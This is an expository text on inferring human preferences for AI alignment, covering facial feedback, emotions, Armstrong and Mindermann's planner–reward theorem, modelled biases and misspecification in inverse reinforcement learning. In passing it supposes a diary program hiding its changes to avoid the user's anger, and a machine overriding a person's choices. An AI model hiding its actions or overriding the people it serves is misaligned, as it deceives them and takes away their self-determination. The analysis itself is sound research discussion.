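People who train a machine by pressing buttons for good and bad behaviour press them often at first but rarely later. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) studied whether trainers' facial expressions could provide the missing feedback. They used TAMER, a method by W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in which an agent learns to predict a trainer's feedback and has no other source of reward. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained an agent to play a version of the video game Super Mario while a camera recorded their faces.

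Only the key presses trained the agent during the visit, because reading faces accurately in a busy museum was too difficult. Li and colleagues later used data from 498 of the visitors to build a neural network that predicted from a trainer's face whether the feedback was positive or negative. In a simulation, they found that an agent could learn from these predictions alone, but that better predictions would improve its play significantly.

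The network was more accurate for visitors who had heard beforehand that their expressions would help to train the agent, and who tended to exaggerate them. Competition between trainers also made their faces more expressive. An exaggerated smile is closer to a button press than to an involuntary reaction, so the network was partly learning to read deliberate teaching, of the kind that assistance games describe. And because it learned to match faces to key presses, its success doesn't show that faces reveal anything the key presses don't.

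In 2020, Yuchen Cui and colleagues presented EMPATHIC, a framework that relies on reactions people have without trying to teach. They recorded people's faces while an agent carried out a task and trained a neural network to infer from the recordings which events were better or worse. The network could then improve the agent's behaviour from live reactions and evaluate a robot's movements in a different task. This comes closer to inferring people's wants from their feelings, although the task defined which outcomes were good.

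TAMER uses its prediction of the trainer's approval as the reward, so it shares the weakness that Laidlaw and colleagues see in RLHF. An agent that amused the trainer would score well even if it played badly. In an assistance game, a machine that identified a joke as the cause of her smile would learn nothing about Mario from it.

### Anger as a disturbance

Russell discusses emotional behaviour in *Human Compatible*, in the chapter on the complications that real people pose for his three principles. He groups it with the limits of human reasoning, because both can lead people to act against their own preferences. But he doesn't want machines to ignore emotions, because he thinks they also reveal what people want. Machines therefore need some understanding of how emotions produce behaviour.

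A simple way to include this in a choice model is to lower β when a person is angry. Suppose the diary program starts with a 5 per cent probability that the man really wants his calendar deleted. Deleting it is worth 1 to him if he does and −2 if he doesn't, and keeping it is worth 0 either way. His angry order to delete it raises the probability to 24 per cent at β = 1 but only to 7 per cent at β = 0.2, so the program learns little from the order when β is low.

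But a lower β only makes him more erratic, whereas anger pushes people towards lashing out in particular. Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad (2022) propose a model that can represent this in *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind*. In the model, emotions can strengthen biases, which distort a person's beliefs, and can give the person a goal that contradicts their general preferences. Emotions and goals change within seconds or minutes, while general preferences change over months or years. The man's love of singing belongs to the slow part of the model and his urge to wipe the calendar to the fast part. They report that the model precisely predicted the states of mind and behaviour of 15 participants after they had fitted it to each one, but 15 people are too few to show how well it would work for people in general.

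Serving the slow preferences and ignoring the fast goals would sometimes be a mistake. The man may have told himself for years that he doesn't mind giving up his evenings for clients, and his outburst may be the first honest sign that he does mind. The program could ask him about the outburst the next morning. If he says he regrets shouting, that favours the disturbance reading, but he may only be embarrassed. His behaviour alone can't show whether the outburst was a disturbance or a sign of what he wants, which is an example of the wider difficulty of separating a planner from its rewards.

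### When feelings are part of the goal

Suppose the program puts the choir practice back and the man sings on Thursday. If his reward function records only where he spends the evening, it gives this outcome the same value as one in which the program asked him first and he never lost his temper. He would clearly prefer the second. The mathematics allows a designer to include his feelings in the reward function. Preferences, as Russell defines them, rank complete futures, and how people feel is part of any future.

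The hard part is deciding how a model should count feelings. A program that manages a man's diary and loses points whenever he is angry could score well by hiding its changes from him. But he wants to avoid anger by having nothing to be angry about. Some people also value painful emotions. A widow might refuse a pill that would end her grief overnight because she thinks her husband's death deserves to be grieved.

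Emotions can also change how much other things matter. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, build on a psychological theory in which emotions help decide which of several competing goals takes priority. They first train an agent to pursue any mixture of goals, such as gaining energy, staying safe and collecting achievements. A second network then sets the weight of each goal based on the agent's situation. It learns to do this from a single higher goal, such as surviving as long as possible.

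Suppose charging the battery scores 5 for energy and 0 for achievement, while exploring scores −1 and 4. With weights of 0.8 for energy and 0.2 for achievement, charging is worth 4 and exploring 0, so the agent charges. If the weights are reversed, charging is worth 1 and exploring 3, so it explores. In Liu and colleagues' simulated worlds, the agent could favour energy early on and switch to achievement once it could no longer recharge. It did better than the agents they tested with fixed or hand-written priorities.

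Liu and colleagues define an emotional preference as only this learned shift in priorities. They don't claim that the agent feels anything or that they have modelled human emotion as a whole. By their definition, a well-designed battery manager could have emotional preferences, while the widow's grief would count only to the extent that it changed which goals she pursued. Their agent's emotions are also only a means to a higher goal that the designers chose. The experiments involved no people, so they don't show that human emotions serve a higher goal or that a machine could infer such a goal from human emotions.

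### Do faces show what people feel?

All methods that start from facial expressions assume that these expressions depend on emotions in a way an observer can learn. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026) traces a strong version of this idea to Charles Darwin, who argued that emotional expressions are innate. He inspired later theories that all humans share a small set of basic emotions, each with its own expression.

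Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues challenged those theories in a 2019 review. They concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but much of the time they don't, and they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) describes a study in which actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 categories of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions. Viewers also read the same faces differently depending on whether they knew the scenario.

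Ong and colleagues report that people from different cultures interpret the same faces in systematically different ways, and that East Asian participants look at the eyes for longer than Western participants do. *Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing* (Ong, Soh and colleagues, 2019) adds that what causes shame, and what people do about it, also varies by culture. If a robot learned the 30 per cent figure for unwanted risotto in one country, it might often serve people in another country risotto they don't want.

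Defenders of the models can reply that they don't need a universal code of expressions. They combine the face with the situation and give more weight to whichever is more informative. Suppose a man who has just lost his job is smiling, and that happiness and sadness are equally common overall. If 10 per cent of people who lose their jobs are happy and 80 per cent of people who smile are, the probability that he is happy is

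0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

In experiments by Ong and colleagues, this rule accurately predicted how people combined the outcome of a gamble with a player's face or words. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* (2024) later applied the same rule and found that people combine face and context less fully and less uniformly than the rule predicts.

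There is also evidence that faces carry more information than the sceptics' examples suggest. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions from North America, Europe and Japan and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish between emotional experiences.

The criticism defeats a machine that gives every smile the same fixed meaning, but it is weaker against one that learns how a particular person expresses herself in particular situations. But to judge what she probably feels about an event, the machine must already have a good idea of what she wants and expects. The more it relies on the situation to interpret her face, the less it can use her face to correct its assumptions about her.

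### Are emotions judgements of value?

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has a different reason to doubt that emotions are raw data about preferences. In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), she argues that emotions are judgements of value. To grieve is to judge that someone very important to one's own life is gone. To be angry is, roughly, to judge that somebody has wrongfully damaged something one cares about.

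If she is right, the man's outburst expresses a claim that may be mistaken. Perhaps the choirmaster had already cancelled Thursday's practice. If the man learned this, he might well calm down, though he would love singing as much as before. Or he might stay angry because he objected to the program's failure to consult him. Putting the practice back would then not address his objection, and an apology might be better.

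Ong and colleagues recognise that a model that records only the intensity of a man's anger, say 6 out of 7, can't distinguish anger about a bad outcome from anger about the unfair process that led to it. They suggest that models written as programs could represent who or what an emotion is about, and why.

Such a model would closely resemble Nussbaum's view, since appraisal also makes emotions depend on what people believe and care about. A standard objection to her view is that emotions sometimes persist despite a person's judgement, as when a passenger is terrified of flying but sincerely believes that the aeroplane is safe. Nussbaum can answer that people hold contradictory judgements, and that the passenger hasn't fully given up the belief that she is in danger. The modellers can instead say that her fear is a disturbance, and that a machine planning her holiday should give more weight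 to what she believes.

The remaining disagreement is about what a machine should do once it has understood an emotion. A preference model treats the man's anger about not being consulted as a drawback to weigh against the time that consulting him would take. If his anger is a judgement that the program wronged him, the program also has to consider whether he is right, which it can't determine from the strength of his preference.

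## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

When the man shouted at his calendar program, he may have been making a mistake or showing what he wanted, and all behaviour raises the same question. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalise this question by modelling a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents everything the person wants. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, and it represents how well or badly the person pursues what they want, including their biases and false beliefs.

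An observer sees only a person's policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward function. A machine meant to help that person needs this split because it should serve their wants and make up for their mistakes.

### Three readings of a cigarette

Suppose a woman smokes one cigarette every evening and says, as she puts it out, that she wants to stop tomorrow. Here are three ways to explain her:

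- Rational: the cigarette is worth 2 to her after all its costs, going without is worth 0, and she picks the better option. She talks about stopping because it pleases her sister.
- Biased: the cigarette brings pleasure worth 4 at once and harm worth 7 the next day, so she would be better off without it. But she divides whatever is one day away by 2 and whatever is two days away by 3. In the evening the cigarette seems worth 4 − 7/2 = 0.5, so she smokes it. Tomorrow's cigarette seems worth 4/2 − 7/3 = −0.33, so she sincerely intends to go without.
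- Anti-rational: the cigarette is worth −2 to her, and she always picks the worst option she has. She also hates talking about stopping, which is why she does it.

All three readings predict that she will smoke the same cigarette and say the same words. But a machine that accepted the rational reading would keep her supplied with cigarettes, one that accepted the biased reading would help her keep her resolution, and one that accepted the anti-rational reading would take away her cigarettes and nearly everything else she chooses.

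Most people would find the biased reading plausible and the anti-rational one absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that nothing in her behaviour justifies that judgement. Asking her doesn't help, because her answer is just more behaviour that either reading can explain.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the woman's complete policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, so it can't learn anything more by watching her. Observing someone in more environments can remove some of the ambiguity that remains when an observer assumes optimal behaviour, but it can't separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make.

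For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy is enough.

For example, suppose the woman has one decision, to smoke or not, and three possible reward functions, under which smoking is better, worse or just as good. A planner specifies what she does under each reward function, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners. Whichever reward function is correct, she smokes under four of the eight planners. If the observer starts with all planners and all reward functions equally probable and then sees her smoke, each reward function still has a probability of one third. The observer can rule out some pairings of planner and reward function, but has learned nothing about what she wants.

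A machine's possible regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best policy, is therefore large. Suppose a machine decides whether to order cigarettes for a woman, and the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. If it always orders them and she would rather it didn't, its regret is 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, its expected score is 0 instead of 1, so its regret is 1 whatever she wants, and no policy can guarantee less. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that when a machine's reward signal might be corrupted in any way, every policy risks at least half the maximum regret. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the same is true when a machine knows nothing about someone's planner, the process that turns their preferences into actions.

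### Does a preference for simple explanations help?

Scientists also face many hypotheses that fit their data, and they usually favour the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. One might expect it to eliminate a planner that ignores what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does the reverse. They begin with three degenerate pairs, which fit any policy whatsoever:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her policy regardless. The woman smokes, but no outcome is better or worse for her than any other.
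- She wants only to do exactly what she does. Her reward is 1 for each action in her policy and 0 for anything else, and she picks whatever has the highest immediate reward.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does. Her reward is −1 for each action in her policy and 0 for anything else, and she picks whatever has the lowest immediate reward.

Economists have a construction much like the second pair. If the woman smokes on 95 per cent of evenings, an observer can set the reward for smoking at log 0.95, or −0.05, and the reward for going without at log 0.05, or −3.0. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that this construction fits observed behaviour perfectly but generally produces a reward function that differs from the true one.

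Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. If a pair fits the woman's policy, applying its planner to its reward function produces the policy in one short step, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. A few short steps also turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so none of those can be much more complex than the policy.

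Suppose the shortest program for her policy takes 1,000,000 bits and each step takes 100 bits. Every pair that fits the policy then needs at least 999,900 bits, because a shorter pair plus one 100-bit step would give a program for the policy shorter than 1,000,000 bits. The degenerate pairs need only a few hundred bits more than that minimum.

The true pair of planner and reward function has another rival, the pair with both reversed. In the reversed pair, she wants the opposite of what she really wants and pursues it in the opposite way, so it fits her policy equally well. Writing it down takes only two extra minus signs. If these add 3 bits, and the observer halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, the reversed pair starts out one eighth as probable as the true one. No observation of her behaviour will change this ratio.

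The last step is to argue that a reasonable pair, one that matches human judgements about what is rational, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. In experiments on anchoring, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each bid is a mistake, for every person and every product. The degenerate pairs don't need this information, since in the second, for instance, nobody ever makes a mistake.

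Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer also can't read those numbers off the policy, because people disagree about them. They cite research showing that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the independence axiom. Some changed their minds when the researchers argued for the other answer. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that separates wants from mistakes, without finding one.

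### How much of this is proved?

Any reward function fits any policy given a suitable planner, and the three degenerate pairs always fit. Both results are theorems, as is the regret bound, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from Everitt and colleagues.

The results about simplicity are only semi-formal because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the character "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which steps such as applying a planner or adding a minus sign are short. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, though the assumption seems mild. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the pair in which she wants nothing. Nor does it exclude the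 other two if a planner can read the program that computes the reward function.

The weakest part of the argument is the conjecture that the reasonable pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. The reasonable pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the policy. If the brain contained something like a list of wants and a procedure for pursuing them, the shortest program for the woman's behaviour might well include both.

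A defender of Occam's razor could also object that the argument would count against using simplicity in physics, where it seems to work well. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and a starting state, and degenerate pairs fit that history too, such as an empty starting state with "laws" that list everything that will ever happen. The analogy is weaker than it looks because physicists use laws mainly to predict what happens, or would happen in other conditions. The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem can already do this for the woman but still doesn't know which of her actions to help with.

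These objections do not rule out the reversed pair. Even if the reasonable pair is the simplest of all, its opposite is only a few bits more complex, and might be the simplest in a slightly different description language.

### Normative assumptions and Hume's gap

Since neither behaviour nor simplicity can separate the planner from the reward function, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which reward functions are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and they can't come from observation alone. One example is the assumption that people don't usually pursue the opposite of what they want. People often agree when they explain one another's behaviour, so they must already share such assumptions. *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, a follow-up by Armstrong, argues that a simple assumption may be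 enough to single out a reasonable reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Hume argued that nobody can derive what ought to be from premises that describe only what is. In their version, the woman's behaviour is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought".

The comparison needs some care, because what a person wants looks like a fact about her mind. If so, the gap is between facts about behaviour and facts about psychology, and looking inside her head might help to close it. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to call, which will win her the money unless he holds one unlikely hand. She might want the money, or she might want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win. The call is the same either way, but her reasoning could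 show which she wants. If she calls because her calculations from the cards lead her to expect a win, she wants the money. If she calls because Bob's confident manner leads her to expect a loss, she wants Bob.

An observer who could see the calculation would still need to know which quantity in it stands for "the chance that Alice wins". For a human brain, identifying that quantity would itself require interpretation. A complete description of the smoker's brain might reveal a craving, a resolution and a fear of illness, but not which of them a machine should serve. Calling the craving a mistake is a judgement about how she ought to act by her own standards, so Hume's point does apply here.

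Correct assumptions could also lead a machine to take control. If it correctly infers that a person acts against her own reward function, it will calculate that she gains whenever it overrides her policy with a better one. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their formalism does not yet account for self-determination.

### Building in known biases

If the woman's trouble is impatience, a designer can put impatience into the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. The constant k sets how impatient the person is, and the smoker in the biased reading has a k of 1. She would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because $110 tomorrow counts for only $55. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, since these count for $3.44 and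 $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. This reversal never happens with exponential discounting, which uses the constant discount factor of an MDP.

Evans and colleagues distinguish naive hyperbolic discounters, who don't foresee that they will change their minds, from sophisticated ones, who do. A naive smoker keeps a packet in the kitchen because she is sure she won't open it, while a sophisticated smoker gives the packet to a neighbour.

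In the main example, people walk through a small town to find a meal. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, which leads past a doughnut shop, and she eats doughnuts instead. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to an identical shop nearer to her. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the temptation. The program takes many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random error and calculates how probable each one is, given the routes people took.

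The model infers from Alice's walk that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, her walk has another possible explanation. She may have wanted noodles, not known the shop was closed, and settled for the café.

Evans and colleagues then gave the program three walks by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by Beth's long route. The program put the probability that she preferred the café at 59 per cent. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts, and could explain the long walk only as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is compatible with an even split and is weak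 evidence that people make inferences in the way the program models them.

Their other experiments support it further. When 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had chosen the café before, they rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the most plausible explanation. Other participants, who had no such background and wrote their own explanations, mentioned mistaken beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program also ranked those explanations higher.

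The method depends on an assumption about which planners are possible. Each planner on its list models a person who pursues what they want with some impatience, ignorance and random error, and none models a person who pursues the opposite. The designers also chose to put impatience in the planner. Someone who thinks it reasonable to live for the moment would put it in the reward function, and the model would fit the walks just as well. The method supplies normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann ask for and checks them against ordinary people's judgements, so it doesn't refute their theorem.

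Identifying the right bias is also difficult. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because he underestimated the work. A machine that accounted only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that he could do it again.

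Even a designer who knows exactly which bias someone has may not be able to work out what she wants. If the smoker's pleasure is worth 4 and her k is 1, she smokes whenever the harm is less than 8. She would smoke at a harm of 3, when the cigarette is worth it overall, and also at 7, when it isn't. Her remark about tomorrow would help if the machine could trust it, because she would intend to stop only if the harm was above 6. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove more generally that when a person discounts the future hyperbolically, or in any other non-exponential way, inverse reinforcement learning usually can't infer enough about the reward function to identify the best policy.

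Some biases make a person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a situation in which a rational person acts the same way whatever her reward function is, while an optimist's action reveals hers. The same could happen in a raffle, where someone who judges the odds correctly may buy no ticket, while someone who overrates her luck buys one for the prize she wants most.

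### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every human bias, so they tested whether a machine could learn the planner from data. Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Training can adjust the network when the rewards are known, the rewards when the planner is known, or both together.

The theorem rules out separating what people want from their mistakes without any assumptions, so the researchers looked for weak ones. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This prevents the machine from explaining each task with a different planner, but it still allows a planner that always pursues the opposite of the person's goals, so they added one of two further assumptions. In one version of the method, the machine knows what the person wants in some of the tasks and learns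 her planner from those. The other version assumes that she is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

No real people took part. Simulated walkers moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Some walkers were optimal, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or hyperbolic discounters of the naive or sophisticated kind. Each came in a version with random errors and a version without. The machine inferred rewards from 8,000 demonstrations, or from 1,000 when it used the other 7,000 to learn the planner from known rewards. Shah and colleagues then measured how much true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred ones. The averages over all twelve kinds of walker were as follows:

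| How the machine treats the planner | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns it, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Assumes optimal behaviour | 67.0% |
| Learns it with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the planner beat both standard assumptions on average. But without the near-optimal starting point, the same method earned almost no reward on the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests this would happen, because the network can fit the walks with rewards that have little to do with the true ones.

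Shah and colleagues thought the gains were less impressive than the table might suggest, because the network was a poor planner. When they replaced it with an exact planning algorithm, the share for an optimal walker rose from 87–89 per cent to 98. The exact algorithm did better than the learned planners for every kind of walker without random errors, including the biased ones. It did worse for most kinds of walker with random errors, sometimes falling below 10 per cent. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, designers would need to combine flexible learning with what psychologists already know about biases.

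Both versions of the method depend on a normative assumption. One version assumes that people are close to optimal, which means that they mostly get what they want. The other assumes that the machine is given what someone wants in certain tasks, so a person must already have worked it out. This may be easy when the task is to reach the exit of a maze, but nobody can label what the smoker wants on a given evening without first deciding which interpretation of her behavior is correct.

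### Mistakes as a sensible use of limited thought

Another reply is to explain mistakes instead of listing them. Resource rationality is the theory that people make the best use they can of limited time, memory and attention, so an apparent error may be a sensible way to save effort. For example, the cyclist sometimes took the worse road because comparing routes was tiring. If the theory is right, designers should be able to derive many separate biases from this one principle and an estimate of how much effort thinking takes.

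Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to driving in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. They assume that a driver plans with a simplified picture of the road, which she chooses by weighing the quality of the resulting plan against the number of objects in the picture. Suppose she wants to overtake a car while another is in the passing lane and a third is parked at the roadside. A plan that considers only the car ahead is worth 2, and one that also considers the car in the passing lane is worth 8. Adding the parked car leaves the value at 8. If the attention each object requires subtracts 1, the three pictures are worth 1, 6 and 5, so she chooses the second and ignores the parked car.

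Drivers also have habits of attention. Someone who learned to drive in southern California may overlook ice and drive straight over it. A machine that assumed she had seen the ice would infer that she didn't mind skidding.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and tried to recover these habits from 125 drives per driver. They did best with habits that mattered little, such as ignoring traffic cones. A habit of ignoring parked cars was harder to detect because the risk of a serious crash made most drivers with that habit pay attention to parked cars anyway. They also tested the method on simulated drivers in traffic scenes recorded from real roads.

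In these experiments the machine was given the reward function, which included 100 for arriving and −100 for hitting a parked car, and had to infer only the biases. In the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, both are unknown, so the effort of thinking becomes another quantity that can be adjusted to explain any behaviour. If the smoker would be 3 better off without her cigarette but 4 worse off from the effort of resisting it, smoking is the sensible choice. It is also sensible if she simply enjoys it. Her behaviour limits only the difference between what she would gain by resisting and how much the effort would take from her.

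Armstrong and Mindermann considered this reply. They accept that many biases might be optimal in the environments where humans evolved, which would give a machine useful expectations about how people plan. But they think this approach would be extremely hard to carry out, and they object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. Resource rationality is probably the best available source of detailed assumptions about how people err. Researchers who use it still have to assume that people are trying to get what they want, and they would need an independent measure of the time and effort thinking takes before they could estimate how far people fall short.

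### Testing people instead of watching them

Two papers from 2026 study people who are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers someone whose choices improve until, on average, they are as good as the best policy's. Without further assumptions, an observer can work out which action she prefers in each state but can't infer anything general about how she ranks the others. Assuming she is Boltzmann-rational lets the observer bound the error in the inferred rewards. The paper acknowledges that this isn't a realistic model of limited minds, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every option.

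Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study someone whose perception of the results is biased. Suppose one café serves good coffee on 60 per cent of visits and another on 20 per cent, and a customer remembers half of her bad visits as good ones. She will believe that the rates are 80 and 60 per cent. An unbiased customer in a town where those are the true rates would make the same choices with the same probabilities, so an observer could not distinguish the two customers by watching their choices for longer. A machine advising either of them on whether the coffee was worth its price would have to guess whether that customer's memory was biased.

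Biechy and colleagues show that an experiment can expose a different bias, confirmation bias. In their model, a customer who is confident that a café is good reinterprets nearly every bad visit as a good one. If the machine arranges a long enough run of bad coffee, an unbiased customer gives up on the café while the biased one keeps going back. They give a formula for how long the run must be. The test requires that the customer start out confident and that the machine be able to control what she is served, and it can fail for the fixed kind of bias in the previous example.

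This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer already knows how a person would respond to every possible experiment. Biechy and colleagues compare two possible customers who both want good coffee and differ only in how they perceive it. If the machine also considered a customer who wanted bad coffee and always pursued the opposite of what she wanted, it couldn't rule her out with any amount of bad coffee.

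Language models are another possible source of normative assumptions. They learn from large amounts of text in which people explain, excuse and criticise one another's behaviour, so a model could plausibly rate the biased reading of the smoker as more likely than the anti-rational one. This is consistent with the theorem, because the rating draws on more than the smoker's own behaviour. But writing is behaviour too, and a designer who uses these ratings has to assume that the writers were mostly sincere and mostly right. The model would also inherit the writers' disagreements, such as whether the evening cigarette is a weakness or her own business.

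## What happens when the model of human behaviour is wrong

Any model of human behaviour will leave out some biases and be wrong about how some people choose. AI researchers call this mismatch between assumed and actual behaviour misspecification. Its effect depends on how much of the error carries over to the inferred reward function, which represents what people want. Designers can rely on gradual improvements to the model to make machines safer if small errors in it cause only small errors in the reward function, but not if a small error can cause a large one.

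### Mistaking impatience for indifference

The woman on the café street walked past a café one step away, with a reward of 1, for one three steps away, with a reward of r. Because the second café is two steps further, the lower bound on r is 1/γ², where γ is her discount factor. This gave a bound of about 1.23 at γ = 0.9, but it would be 4 at γ = 0.5.

Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9, but she is less patient and hers is 0.5. If r is 3, she stops at the near café, because it is worth 0.5 to her and the far one only 0.375. The observer concludes that r is at most 1.23, mistaking her impatience for indifference to good coffee. The observer can also overestimate how much she values better coffee. If her discount factor is 0.9 and r is 1.5, she walks to the far café, and an observer who assumes 0.5 concludes that the far café is at least four times as good as the near one.

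These are large mistakes about her patience. If the observer assumes 0.89 instead of 0.9, the lower bound moves only from 1.23 to 1.26. The error in the reward shrinks with the error in the model, but only because r is the observer's only unknown.

### What it takes for a model to be robust

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) compares two rules for turning a reward function into a policy: f, which the machine assumes people follow, and g, which they actually follow. The machine observes a person's policy and looks for a reward function that would produce that policy under f. Informally, f is robust to misspecification with g if every reward function the machine could find this way is close enough to the person's real one.

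Formally, write R₁ ≡ R₂ if two reward functions are close enough for the designer's purposes. Then f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), R₁ ≡ R₂. The machine's answer is acceptable although its model is wrong.
2. f can produce every policy that g can produce, so the machine never observes behaviour that it considers impossible.
3. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), R₁ ≡ R₂. The machine's answer would also be acceptable if people did follow f. This excludes cases where g happens to avoid the blind spots of f.
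4. f and g are different.

Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether two reward functions are close enough. The looser standard requires them to have the same best policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate worked out which errors each of the usual models of behaviour is robust to. The model of perfectly optimal behaviour isn't robust to any misspecification under either standard. Under the looser standard, Boltzmann rationality is robust as long as people take every action sometimes and, in each situation, take the best actions most often. Under the stricter standard, it is robust only to a wrong value of β, and the maximum-entropy model is robust only to a wrong value for the weight it places on randomness.

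Suppose a cyclist has three routes to work, with utilities of 3, 2 and 0. She takes the best route 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time, however bad they are. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality will correctly infer which route is best, but it will also infer that the other two are equally good, so it can't help her choose between them when the best route is closed. If she instead follows the Boltzmann formula and the machine's only mistake is to assume half her real β, it will infer differences in utility that are twice the real ones but still rank the routes correctly.

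A model can tolerate an error only if it distinguishes between reward functions whose differences don't matter. Boltzmann rationality is sensitive to the scale of the rewards, which doesn't affect how policies rank. A mistake about β, which sets how reliably the person chooses better actions, therefore changes only the scale of the inferred rewards and does no harm. The optimal model depends only on which actions are best, so it has no harmless detail for a mistake to change. Boltzmann rationality tolerates a wrong β only if the person's true β is the same in every situation, though it may depend on what she wants, so the result doesn't cover carelessness that varies with tiredness.

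### When tiny errors have no safe limit

A designer might accept a slightly wrong ranking, so Skalse and Abate also measure how far apart two reward functions are. They remove the differences due to shaping and redistribution, rescale what remains of each function to a standard length, and take half the straight-line distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance also limits how much could be lost by optimising one function instead of the other.

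By this measure, the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models are robust to an error when the person still acts exactly as the model predicts for someone with slightly different rewards. They aren't robust to errors in the discount factor or in the environment's dynamics (the probabilities of what follows each action). With even a tiny error in either, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward function will be within 0.5 of the true one, a distance that corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between them. This result holds for all three standard models, though for the discount factor it requires that people's actions affect what happens next.

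In the café street example, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor can lead the machine to recommend the wrong café. Suppose r is 2, the woman's discount factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. Her walk fits the true rewards, but it fits equally well if they also include a bonus of 89 for setting off past the near café and a penalty of 100 one step later, because the two cancel out at a discount factor of 0.89. If somebody later corrects the discount factor to 0.9 but keeps these rewards, the penalty counts for 90, which lowers the far café's value by 1, from 1.46 to 0.46. The near café is worth 0.9, so the machine recommends it even though the woman prefers the far one.

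Skalse and Abate similarly prove that, under any continuous model of behaviour, opposite preferences can produce almost identical behaviour. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee by 0.001. At β = 1, he chooses tea 50.025 per cent of the time. If he preferred coffee by the same amount, he would choose tea 49.975 per cent of the time. A tiny error in the model, or in the machine's estimate of how often he chooses tea, can therefore reverse the preference it infers.

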